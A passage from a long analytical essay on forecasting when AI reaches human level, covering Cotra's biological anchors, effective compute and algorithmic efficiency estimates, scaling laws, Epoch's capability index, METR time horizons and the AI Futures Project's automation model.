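Other critics thought the anchor was too high. Marius Hobbhahn would have cut its weight to 3%, because evolution searches so inefficiently. Karnofsky also considered it very conservative. AlphaStar is evidence for his view, since its whole training run used less computation than one second of evolution by Cotra's estimate. It seems fair to accept that 10⁴¹ FLOP is probably enough, but a developer would also need a suitable environment and a way to give the model its billions of tries. Karnofsky conceded that this might be prohibitively difficult to set up.

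The reply is weaker on affordability. At 2020 prices, the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP would cost 10²⁴ dollars. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, then level off around 2070 after falling by six orders of magnitude. A dollar would then buy 10²³ FLOP, and a trillion dollars would buy 10³⁵. That is enough for the medium-horizon anchor and all the cheaper ones, to which Cotra gave 65% of the weight, but it is a thousand times too little for the long-horizon anchor and a million times too little for evolution. Unless better algorithms close the gap, the evolution anchor, which is the easiest to defend as a limit, gives no date this century. The anchors that do give one depend on horizon lengths and scaling assumptions that Yudkowsky had no reason to accept.

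Karnofsky also sometimes treated the result as an estimate rather than a limit. His summary of Cotra's conclusions gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. He suspected these dates were too late, but said his own best guesses were similar, partly because he preferred to err on the cautious side. If the method only bounds the date, the 2055 figure means that the chance by then is at least 50%, which is very little help to someone deciding whether to prepare for 2030.

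## Allowing for better algorithms and longer thinking

Cotra's estimates of training compute assume the algorithms of 2020. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation, so a forecaster has to lower the requirement each year or count each FLOP as worth more. Most do the second, and call the result effective compute:

effective compute = physical training compute × efficiency gain

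The gain from better algorithms is measured relative to a base year. If a 2026 method reaches a given test score with a tenth of the FLOP that a 2020 method needed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with the 2026 method is equivalent to a run of 10²⁷ FLOP with the 2020 method. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used this idea to show bigger training runs and better algorithms on a single graph.

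To project effective compute forward, forecasters multiply four yearly growth factors:

spending on chips × FLOP per dollar × length of the training run × algorithmic efficiency

The first three factors together give the growth in physical compute. The length of the run matters because running the same chips for twice as long gives twice the FLOP. On one set of Epoch AI's figures, physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold, so effective compute grows about 10.7-fold. Other counts put the growth in physical compute at four- to fivefold a year, depending on the models and years they include.

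### Why Cotra's date now looks too late

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compared these growth rates with the ones Cotra had assumed. Her model, and a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson, had effective compute growing about 3.6-fold a year. Alexander describes the distance from the models of 2020 to human-level AI as roughly twelve orders of magnitude. At a steady rate, crossing it takes

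12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years, or 12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years

which is the difference between 2042 and 2032. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because growth in her model slows down over time.

Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computing were close, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She did not account for training runs getting longer. Her largest error was in algorithms, where she assumed an improvement of about 30% a year and Epoch AI found 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in her forecast.

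Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers. They retrained well-known classifiers released between 2012 and 2019, stopping each one when it matched the performance of AlexNet, the best of 2012. The compute needed fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, with a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers couldn't optimise directly for a transformative model that didn't exist yet, as they can for a simple test. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

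A halving every 16 months is a 1.7-fold gain a year. If the true rate is threefold, about a third of her error came from the adjustment and the rest from the study. Alexander explains the rest by saying that matching AlexNet was an easy task, on which researchers had already made most of the available improvements. Later work found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

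### Where the date of 2030 comes from

Alexander took the corrected growth rates from John Crox, who reviewed Davidson's model in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025). According to Alexander, putting Epoch AI's numbers into that model moves human-level AI to 2030. This leaves out half of what Crox did. (Crox also puts the model's original growth rate lower, at about 2.5-fold a year.)

| Change to Davidson's model | Year of full automation |
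|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The second change reduced the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and estimated that training them took about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes six more orders of magnitude, and Crox used that estimate to calculate the new requirement. He conceded that the 2.5% figure is hard to support with evidence. His headline estimate of "around 2030" is an average over scenarios, including some in which growth slows as training runs become too expensive.

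So better measurements of growth moved the date by five or six years. Forecasts of 2030 or earlier also relied on a judgement about how useful AI already was in 2024, and a forecaster who rejects that judgement would predict the mid-2030s.

### Whether the method worked

Alexander thought the framework had held up well and that one bad input had made its answer wrong. He also pointed out that the choice of anchors hardly mattered. Using only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, gives nearly the same date as averaging them all, because the very high and very low anchors cancel out. He was unsure whether this was the method working as intended or good luck.

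Yudkowsky's defenders were more critical of averaging the estimates. They argued that averaging helps when several methods measure the same thing and make unrelated errors, but one lifetime of learning and all of evolution are rival ideas about what a training run resembles. The evolution estimate, which mostly counts computation by nematodes, doesn't become informative because another doubtful estimate errs in the opposite direction. They also argued that Yudkowsky had been right about new methods. Models that reason at length before answering made large gains without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute, and Cotra's model did not account for this. Alexander considered the change too small to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had expected.

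Cotra judged how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they contain almost no information about algorithms in 2020.

Crox's revision is a reason not to credit the anchors with the improved date, because his requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP is based on what existing AI could do rather than on brains. Cotra's growth calculations have now had a real test, and they have worked apart from needing one large correction. The average of the anchors hasn't had such a test, because no one has trained a system that clearly meets her definition of transformative. Crox and Alexander also made their corrections after seeing the rapid progress of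 the early 2020s. A model that matches current opinion after someone has updated two of its inputs is weak evidence for that opinion.

### Efficiency gains that grow with scale

The corrected forecast still uses a single number for algorithmic progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single number is enough in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They defined the efficiency gain as a function of compute. If an old method uses C FLOP and a new one gets the same result with C ÷ f(C) FLOP, the gain is f(C). Multiplying compute by a fixed efficiency factor is correct only if f(C) is the same at every scale.

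It often isn't. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word fragment. Part of the loss is unavoidable, and the rest tends to fall as a power of training compute, in proportion to C^(−α) for the old method and C^(−β) for the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = k × C^(1 − α/β)

where k is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the gain is constant. If the new method's exponent is larger, the gain keeps growing. With α at 0.06 and β at 0.09, for example, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the gain ten times as large, although nobody has invented anything in the meantime.

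Gundlach and colleagues trained small networks of two kinds. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was the standard design for language until about 2017, and the Transformer is the design behind nearly all of today's language models. At around 10¹⁵ FLOP the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, it was 29 times as efficient. They extrapolated to about 10²² FLOP, the 2023 level on the trend line for notable AI models (GPT-4 used over a thousand times as much), and attributed the total gain over an LSTM to three sources:

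- **Switching to the Transformer:** 352-fold
- **Rebalancing model size and data:** 3.7-fold. Until 2022, developers tended to follow a recipe that made models too large for the amount of text they trained on.
- **Everything else they counted:** 2.6-fold

Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The first two grow with the amount of compute and make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, which is less than chips improved in a decade.

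The measured growth in efficiency also depends on which models the forecaster uses for comparison. Suppose developers train ever larger Transformers, each with a feature called mixture-of-experts, which uses only part of the network for each word fragment. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but if the feature's benefit is constant, it stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers, a growth rate of zero. Under that assumption, both rates are correct for the same models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the benefit is larger and grows with scale, so the zero may be too low.

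Multiplying the gains from separate improvements can also overstate their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues measured several changes one at a time, and the gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7. Making all the changes together gave a factor of only 7.9.

The largest weakness in this work is its extrapolation from experiments on networks with at most 29 million parameters to training runs at least ten thousand times larger. A small error in either exponent would change the estimate of 352 considerably. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as Transformers, and better tuning might close some of the gap. The direction of the result seems fairly reliable, because other researchers have also found that Transformers scale better than LSTMs.

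### Better data

Much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better training text. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest made training 12 times as efficient, while switching from the oldest design to the newest made it 3.7 times as efficient.

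Using both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well short of the 44-fold we would get by multiplying their separate gains. Patel and Han warn that small models may benefit most from carefully filtered text, because they have little capacity to waste. They also think newer designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which an efficiency figure at small scale can't show.

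The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of test. One collection of text in the experiment, the Pile, includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code. Models trained on it did worse than models trained on an older and much smaller collection of ordinary web pages, probably because the tests were written in ordinary English prose. A programming test would have favored different text.

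Some gains from data also only help developers catch up with existing models. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability for about 3% of the training compute. This roughly thirtyfold saving doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher, and the method doesn't produce a model better than the best teacher available. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute but lists as a flaw that the concept doesn't distinguish reducing the compute needed for an existing ability from reaching a new one.

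### What a forecaster can do with the rates

Estimates of the yearly gain depend heavily on what they measure. One of the highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects other estimates and adds its author's best guess.

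| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption in 2020 | 1.3 to 1.4 | A future transformative model |
| Patel and Han | 1.6 | Small language models and their text, 2019 to 2025 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 | Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Language models, 2012 to 2023, as they grew |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | 3 (range 1.5 to 64) | Initial training of language models |
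| Epoch AI's later best guess | 10 (range 2 to 50) | All training, including later stages |
| MIRI | 16 or 60, depending on the average | Catching up with a level already reached |

Alexander's correction uses the threefold rate from the 2024 study, whose range runs from roughly Cotra's assumption to far beyond it. Comparing individual models can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to a 240-million-fold gain in a year.

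If gains from better algorithms grow with scale, the four factors aren't independent. A forecaster who expects spending on chips to level off can't set that factor to 1 and keep the threefold gain from algorithms, because part of that gain came from the spending. Forethought estimated the size of this effect using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. With compute growing as it did, the amount needed for a given result halved about every 7 months. With training runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have halved about every 13 months, and nearly all of that reduction comes from a single change, the switch to the Transformer. Crox partly allowed for this dependence by slowing algorithmic progress at half the rate at which he slowed physical compute.

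Larger training runs may also help researchers find better methods by revealing advantages that smaller runs miss. At today's scale, even a clumsy Transformer would easily beat an LSTM, but at a small enough scale researchers might not have noticed the difference. The past rate of algorithmic progress is therefore a poor guide to the future, since progress could slow sharply when compute stops growing, or much better methods could become available at some future scale.

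Answering Cotra's question requires knowing how much algorithmic improvements would help in a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP or more. Nobody has measured that, and the rates in the table come from runs thousands to trillions of times smaller. Effective compute still works reasonably well for comparing models of similar design from neighbouring years. Over decades, or across a change of design, the yearly rate is more a description of past progress than a law forecasters can extrapolate.

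### Byrnes's case for a single graphics card

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks today's algorithms are so far from the best ones that their compute requirements are almost no guide to what human-level AI will need. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that it will need about one gaming graphics card, both to run at human speed and to train from scratch. This is McCarthy's position applied to modern hardware, with the brain added as evidence that the missing idea exists.

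Byrnes worked out the running cost in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He started from Carlsmith's count of spikes through synapses and made three changes:

1. He lowered the top of the range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁴ spikes per second, because he considered 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 spikes per second the better guesses.
2. He allowed 1 FLOP per spike instead of up to 100.
3. He took off a further factor of perhaps 100, because a program can use the brain's method without simulating its neurons. A laptop that multiplies two numbers directly does far less work than one that simulates every transistor in a pocket calculator.

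Byrnes concluded that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, runs at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. He gave a 75% chance that a computer with this card could run an AI as capable in science as the mathematician John von Neumann, once researchers had spent a few years refining the algorithm. He did not justify the factor of 100.

For training, Byrnes observed that a person becomes a competent engineer in about 20 years, so learning takes only 20 times as much computation as a year's work. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 20 years comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP, which would take the card over two decades. In *Foom & Doom 1* he goes further, and expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-3.5's training compute is 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a year's work for the card.

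Cotra's argument about markets ruled out everything below 10²³ FLOP. Byrnes answers a similar argument, that someone would have found a much better method by now if one existed. He gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. When he wrote, no one had proved it despite a million-dollar prize, and he thought the proof might still turn out to be simple.

Memory is a more technical difficulty. Byrnes estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of information, although it has 100 trillion synapses. Jacob Cannell, who has also forecast AI from brain computation, replied that compressing the brain's memory that far would greatly increase the arithmetic, and that training would need enough memory to require about 1,000 graphics cards. Other critics noted that these cards reach their rated speed only on large, regular blocks of arithmetic, while activity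 in the brain is sparse and scattered. Byrnes later raised his memory limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The new limit exceeds the card's 24 gigabytes, but Byrnes kept his headline estimate.

Byrnes also thinks that researchers quickly approach the limit of whatever method they are using, and that very large gains come from switching to another one. Many researchers instead think that a field has thousands of improvements waiting, which together are worth many orders of magnitude. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the 2022 rebalancing, better learning algorithms have improved the efficiency of language models less than tenfold since 2018.

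He checked this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that the 600-fold saving could break down as

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (software tuned to the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

Byrnes offers this split as a plausible story, so it shows only that his estimate is consistent with the total. Even if the split is right, small gains within one method don't show that a vastly better method is achievable. The evidence for that claim is the brain, which uses about a thousandth of Astra's training compute if Carlsmith's central estimate is correct, though it may need so little only because of what evolution built in. Byrnes thinks a small team could work out whatever that was, and this is the source of most of his disagreement with Cotra.

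If Byrnes is right, suitable hardware has been on sale since 2022, and we can't predict when AI will reach human-level intelligence by projecting computing power. He guessed that it would take 5 to 25 years, but he didn't derive that range from computing power.

### Longer reasoning and many copies

Until about 2024, a language model usually used little computation to answer a question, so its training compute was a reasonable guide to what it could do. Reasoning models use more, because they write out intermediate steps, try different approaches and check their work before they answer. Developers train them to do this well by rewarding correct results. The same trained model can then score higher if it has more time to work on an answer.

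For a model the size of GPT-3, a direct answer of 100 word fragments takes 3.5 × 10¹³ FLOP. A reasoning model of that size that writes 100,000 fragments before answering uses about a thousand times as much, though the computation used to train it stays the same. Test scores typically rise by about the same amount each time the reasoning becomes ten times longer, so each further gain takes much more computation than the one before.

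Epoch AI reports an estimate that, on tests of science and mathematics, the step to early reasoning models improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. Like the equivalent figure for better algorithms, this one depends on the task. Longer thinking helps little with a question about an obscure fact if the model never learned that fact. The ability to use extra time also depends on training. Forethought notes that rewarding correct reasoning works poorly in small models because they too rarely produce any to reward.

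Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the disappointment over GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, and the talk that scaling had stopped working. Yet Epoch AI found that models kept improving over the following year with little growth in training compute. A forecaster who looked only at training compute would have expected much slower progress.

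Developers can also run many copies of a model at once. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work by one agent.

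The computation involved may have been modest. Suppose that each agent kept one H100 chip fully busy:

10⁴ agents × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 88 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about 0.3% of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. At the roughly $3 an hour that nanochat's developer paid for each H100, the agents' compute would cost $2.6 million. The real figure could be well above or below this, because many agents can share a chip and a large model needs several chips. On the same assumption, one agent working for an hour would use 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and few people would expect it to solve the problem. The first case uses 880,000 times as much inference compute as the second, with the same training compute.

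The agents' hours may not include all the thinking behind the result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours also aren't interchangeable with one agent working for a century. *GATE* notes that effective compute ignores the difference between calculations that can run side by side and those that must wait for earlier ones. A large team is well suited to finding a proof, because agents can explore many approaches at once and a computer can check whether an argument is valid. Starting a company is harder to divide up, because many decisions depend on how earlier ones turned out. Extra inference compute will therefore help much more with some kinds of work than with others, even with the same trained model.

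## Predicting test results from compute

Forecasters can't tell what a model can do from how much computing went into it, even after allowing for better algorithms and longer thinking. Before training a model, researchers can accurately predict only how well it will predict text. It is much harder to use that to predict test scores, or to use test scores to predict when AI will reach human-level intelligence.

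### How prediction error falls

A language model gives a probability to every word fragment that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that did come next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the results with one formula, known as a scaling law:

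L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of fragments in the training text. E, at 1.69, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other constants were A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. If the developer always balances N and D in the best way, the avoidable part of the loss falls with training compute C as

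L − E = k × C^(−0.154)

where k is a constant. Hoffmann and colleagues' largest model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion fragments, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives its loss as

1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937

Doubling the compute, by making both N and D 1.41 times as large, gives

1.69 + 0.074 + 0.148 = 1.912

The avoidable part shrinks by a tenth, and the typical probability that the model gives to the right fragment rises from 14.4% to 14.8%. Halving the avoidable part takes about 90 times the compute.

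These curves have predicted well. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, according to the company's 2023 technical report. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues count scaling laws among the few inputs to AI forecasting that have real predictive value.

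### Why error is not ability

The loss is an average over all kinds of text. Most of it comes from predicting spellings, names and turns of phrase, and only a little from passages that require arithmetic or a chain of reasoning. A fall in loss from 1.937 to 1.912 could therefore accompany a large gain on a particular test or no gain at all.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. For example, GPT-3 models trained with less than about 2 × 10²² FLOP could hardly add three-digit numbers, while larger ones could. Wei and colleagues called these abilities "emergent", meaning that only the larger models have them, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' scores.

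Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten parts, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the test gives no partial credit. The score is then p¹⁰. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, most of the jumps turned into smooth curves.

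This explained the shape of the jumps but helped forecasters less. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Predicting it requires an accurate estimate of p for a model that doesn't exist yet, and a small error in p becomes a large error in p¹⁰. OpenAI's GPT-4 report describes a successful prediction of the model's pass rate on a set of programming problems, based on models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It also describes a task where prediction failed because larger models had been doing steadily worse and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

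In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed published data on how task scores change with loss. Only 39% of the tasks followed the simple trend forecasters hope for, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could reverse which of two training texts looked better. Later that year Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple had more success. Keeping the ratio of training text to parameters fixed, they predicted accuracy on several common tests directly from compute, for models of up to 17 billion parameters. Developers can therefore often predict scores on familiar tests when they repeat one training recipe at a larger scale, but a forecaster looking ten years ahead can't assume that the recipe will stay the same.

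The trend has already changed once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted later results that were not used to fit it. On three of four measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Much of their extra training rewards correct answers rather than accurate text prediction, so the older scaling laws could not have predicted the gain.

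### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, a way to estimate a model's ability from its loss without using test scores or biology. It is based on a hypothetical judge who reads a text and decides whether a person or a model wrote it. If the judge would need more text than a scientific paper contains to decide, the model can write papers that pass for human ones. Barnett and Besiroglu took this as a sign that the model can also do the intellectual work behind those papers.

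An ideal judge would know the exact probabilities that people and the model give to each fragment. If E really is the unpredictability of human writing, each fragment of human text gives this judge L − E units of evidence on average. The judge decides once the odds are high enough:

fragments needed = s × ln(odds) ÷ (L − E)

Here, s is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal one. For Chinchilla, L − E is 0.247, so at odds of 100 to 1 an ideal judge needs 19 fragments. If, for illustration, a human judge needs 50 times as much text, that is about 930 fragments.

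To pass with a paper of 10,000 fragments, a model would need to reduce L − E to 0.023, which would take about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP of training compute according to Hoffmann's formula. Barnett and Besiroglu treat such figures as upper bounds, because a model can be useful for research even if its style still shows that a model wrote the text. For example, readers can often recognise the prose of today's models, yet agents built on them found the Navier–Stokes solution.

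The bound is very sensitive to its inputs. A tenfold longer text needs about three million times as much compute. With an ideal judge instead of a human one, the same 10,000 fragments need 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, slightly more than Cotra's total for all of evolution. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted Hoffmann's data in 2024 and got a higher E (1.82) and a steeper curve. Their constants lower the bound for the human judge from 3 × 10³⁰ to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

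To fool an ideal judge, a model would have to reproduce whatever reasoning shows up in human papers, which would take an infeasible amount of compute. Fooling a human judge takes less compute, but a paper can look right for 10,000 fragments and still be wrong. The loss also measures how well the model predicts human text, not how human its own text looks. If a model occasionally makes a blunder no person would make, a judge can identify it at once, even though such blunders hardly affect its loss.

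### How Epoch AI combines tests into one index

Forecasters now mostly skip the loss and extrapolate measured performance. One difficulty is that no single test lasts long enough. Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links many tests into one scale. Its central formula is

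score = σ(a × (θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Each model has an ability θ. Each test has a difficulty b, which is the ability that earns a score of 50%, and a slope a, which determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models that share no test still get comparable ability values if other models link their tests.

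An easy test might have b at 120 and a hard one b at 145, both with a slope of 0.1. A model at 130 scores 73% on the easy test and 18% on the hard one. A model at 150 scores 95% and 62%, so it has little room left to improve on the easy test but more on the hard one. Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so zero has no meaning on this scale and its points are not percentages.

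The formula does not include compute. Forecasting the index from compute requires fitting a second line, such as one for points gained per tenfold increase in effective compute. That line is partly circular, because effective compute includes the efficiency of new algorithms, which researchers estimate from how well models perform. If scores rise faster than expected, researchers can always conclude that effective compute did too. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score grew 90% faster from April 2024 than it had before, around the time reasoning models were emerging, so a line fitted to earlier models would have given forecasts that were too low.

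The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Most of Epoch AI's evidence for it comes from mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can train models on the results. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's comparison showed no acceleration. It came from WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

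### How METR fits a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Models usually finish these tasks much faster than people do, so the horizon is not how long a model can work alone. Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes, and found that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

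METR (2026) set out the fitting procedure in March. The organisation has about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, and each model typically tries each task eight times. The chance of success on a task that takes people a time t is

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

A computer picks the h and β that make the model's actual successes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is only about 70 minutes when h is 12 hours and β is 0.6.

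METR gave Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model early in 2026, a horizon of 12 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, reported the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Reasonable changes to the analysis also moved the central figure:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 12 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
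| Using only tasks that METR had kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | about 8 hours, very uncertain |

In the second row, a better record surprisingly gives a lower horizon. The formula gives a capable model almost no chance of failing a very easy task, so a few such failures flatten the curve and stretch it towards longer tasks. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

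The growth rate is steadier than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, varied the treatment of human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Changing the tasks had a larger effect. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR replaced its 170 tasks with a revised set of 228. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more.

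Multiplying a task's human completion time by a given factor may not always make it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard tasks of each length are for 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's horizons rose through most of that 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4, at about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, so some of the fast growth after 2023 may come from how the horizon is measured.

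METR plots time horizons against release dates, not compute, and horizons are only loosely linked to compute. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had thought that much bigger training runs might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Several developers trained models with far more compute than GPT-4, but no very large jump in horizons followed. Horizons also vary with the kind of task. METR (2026) warned in January that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual work on a computer than for software.

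By early 2026 the best models were succeeding at most of METR's tasks. In January Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but within two months she thought this was much too low. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

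### From effective compute to automated research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, uses these measures to estimate when AI research will be automated. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates a feedback loop in which more training compute and better algorithms raise effective compute, which makes AI better at coding and research. Better AI then speeds up the search for better algorithms, which raises effective compute again.

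The first milestone is the Automated Coder, which the project defines as the point where a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model estimates this point by extrapolating METR's time horizons as a function of effective compute. AI then has to acquire what the forecasters call research taste, or skill at choosing which experiments to run. A Superhuman AI Researcher has enough research taste that a company would prefer an all-AI staff to the best human researchers working without AI.

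To get from time horizons to an Automated Coder, a forecaster has to choose the horizon that counts, and has to decide whether each doubling takes as much effective compute as the one before. Suppose that effective compute grows steadily, the horizon starts at 12 hours, and the next doubling takes 131 days. The waiting time is then:

| Horizon required | Each doubling 10% easier | No change | Each doubling 10% harder |
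|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 1.9 years | 2.7 years | 3.7 years |
| 1,000 working years | 3.0 years | 6.2 years | 15 years |

Some argue that growth in the horizon must speed up at some point, because an AI able to do everything people do would have no limit on its horizon. METR notes that there is very little data on how much it will speed up, and that this one parameter can move the Automated Coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2050. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged both problems and doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

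In August they therefore added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They extrapolate uplift − 1, so that no speedup counts as zero. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift − 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

which leads to May 2028. Uplift is easier to interpret than a horizon of 1,000 years but harder to measure. In one METR study developers worked only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, in a survey, put their own speedup at 4.

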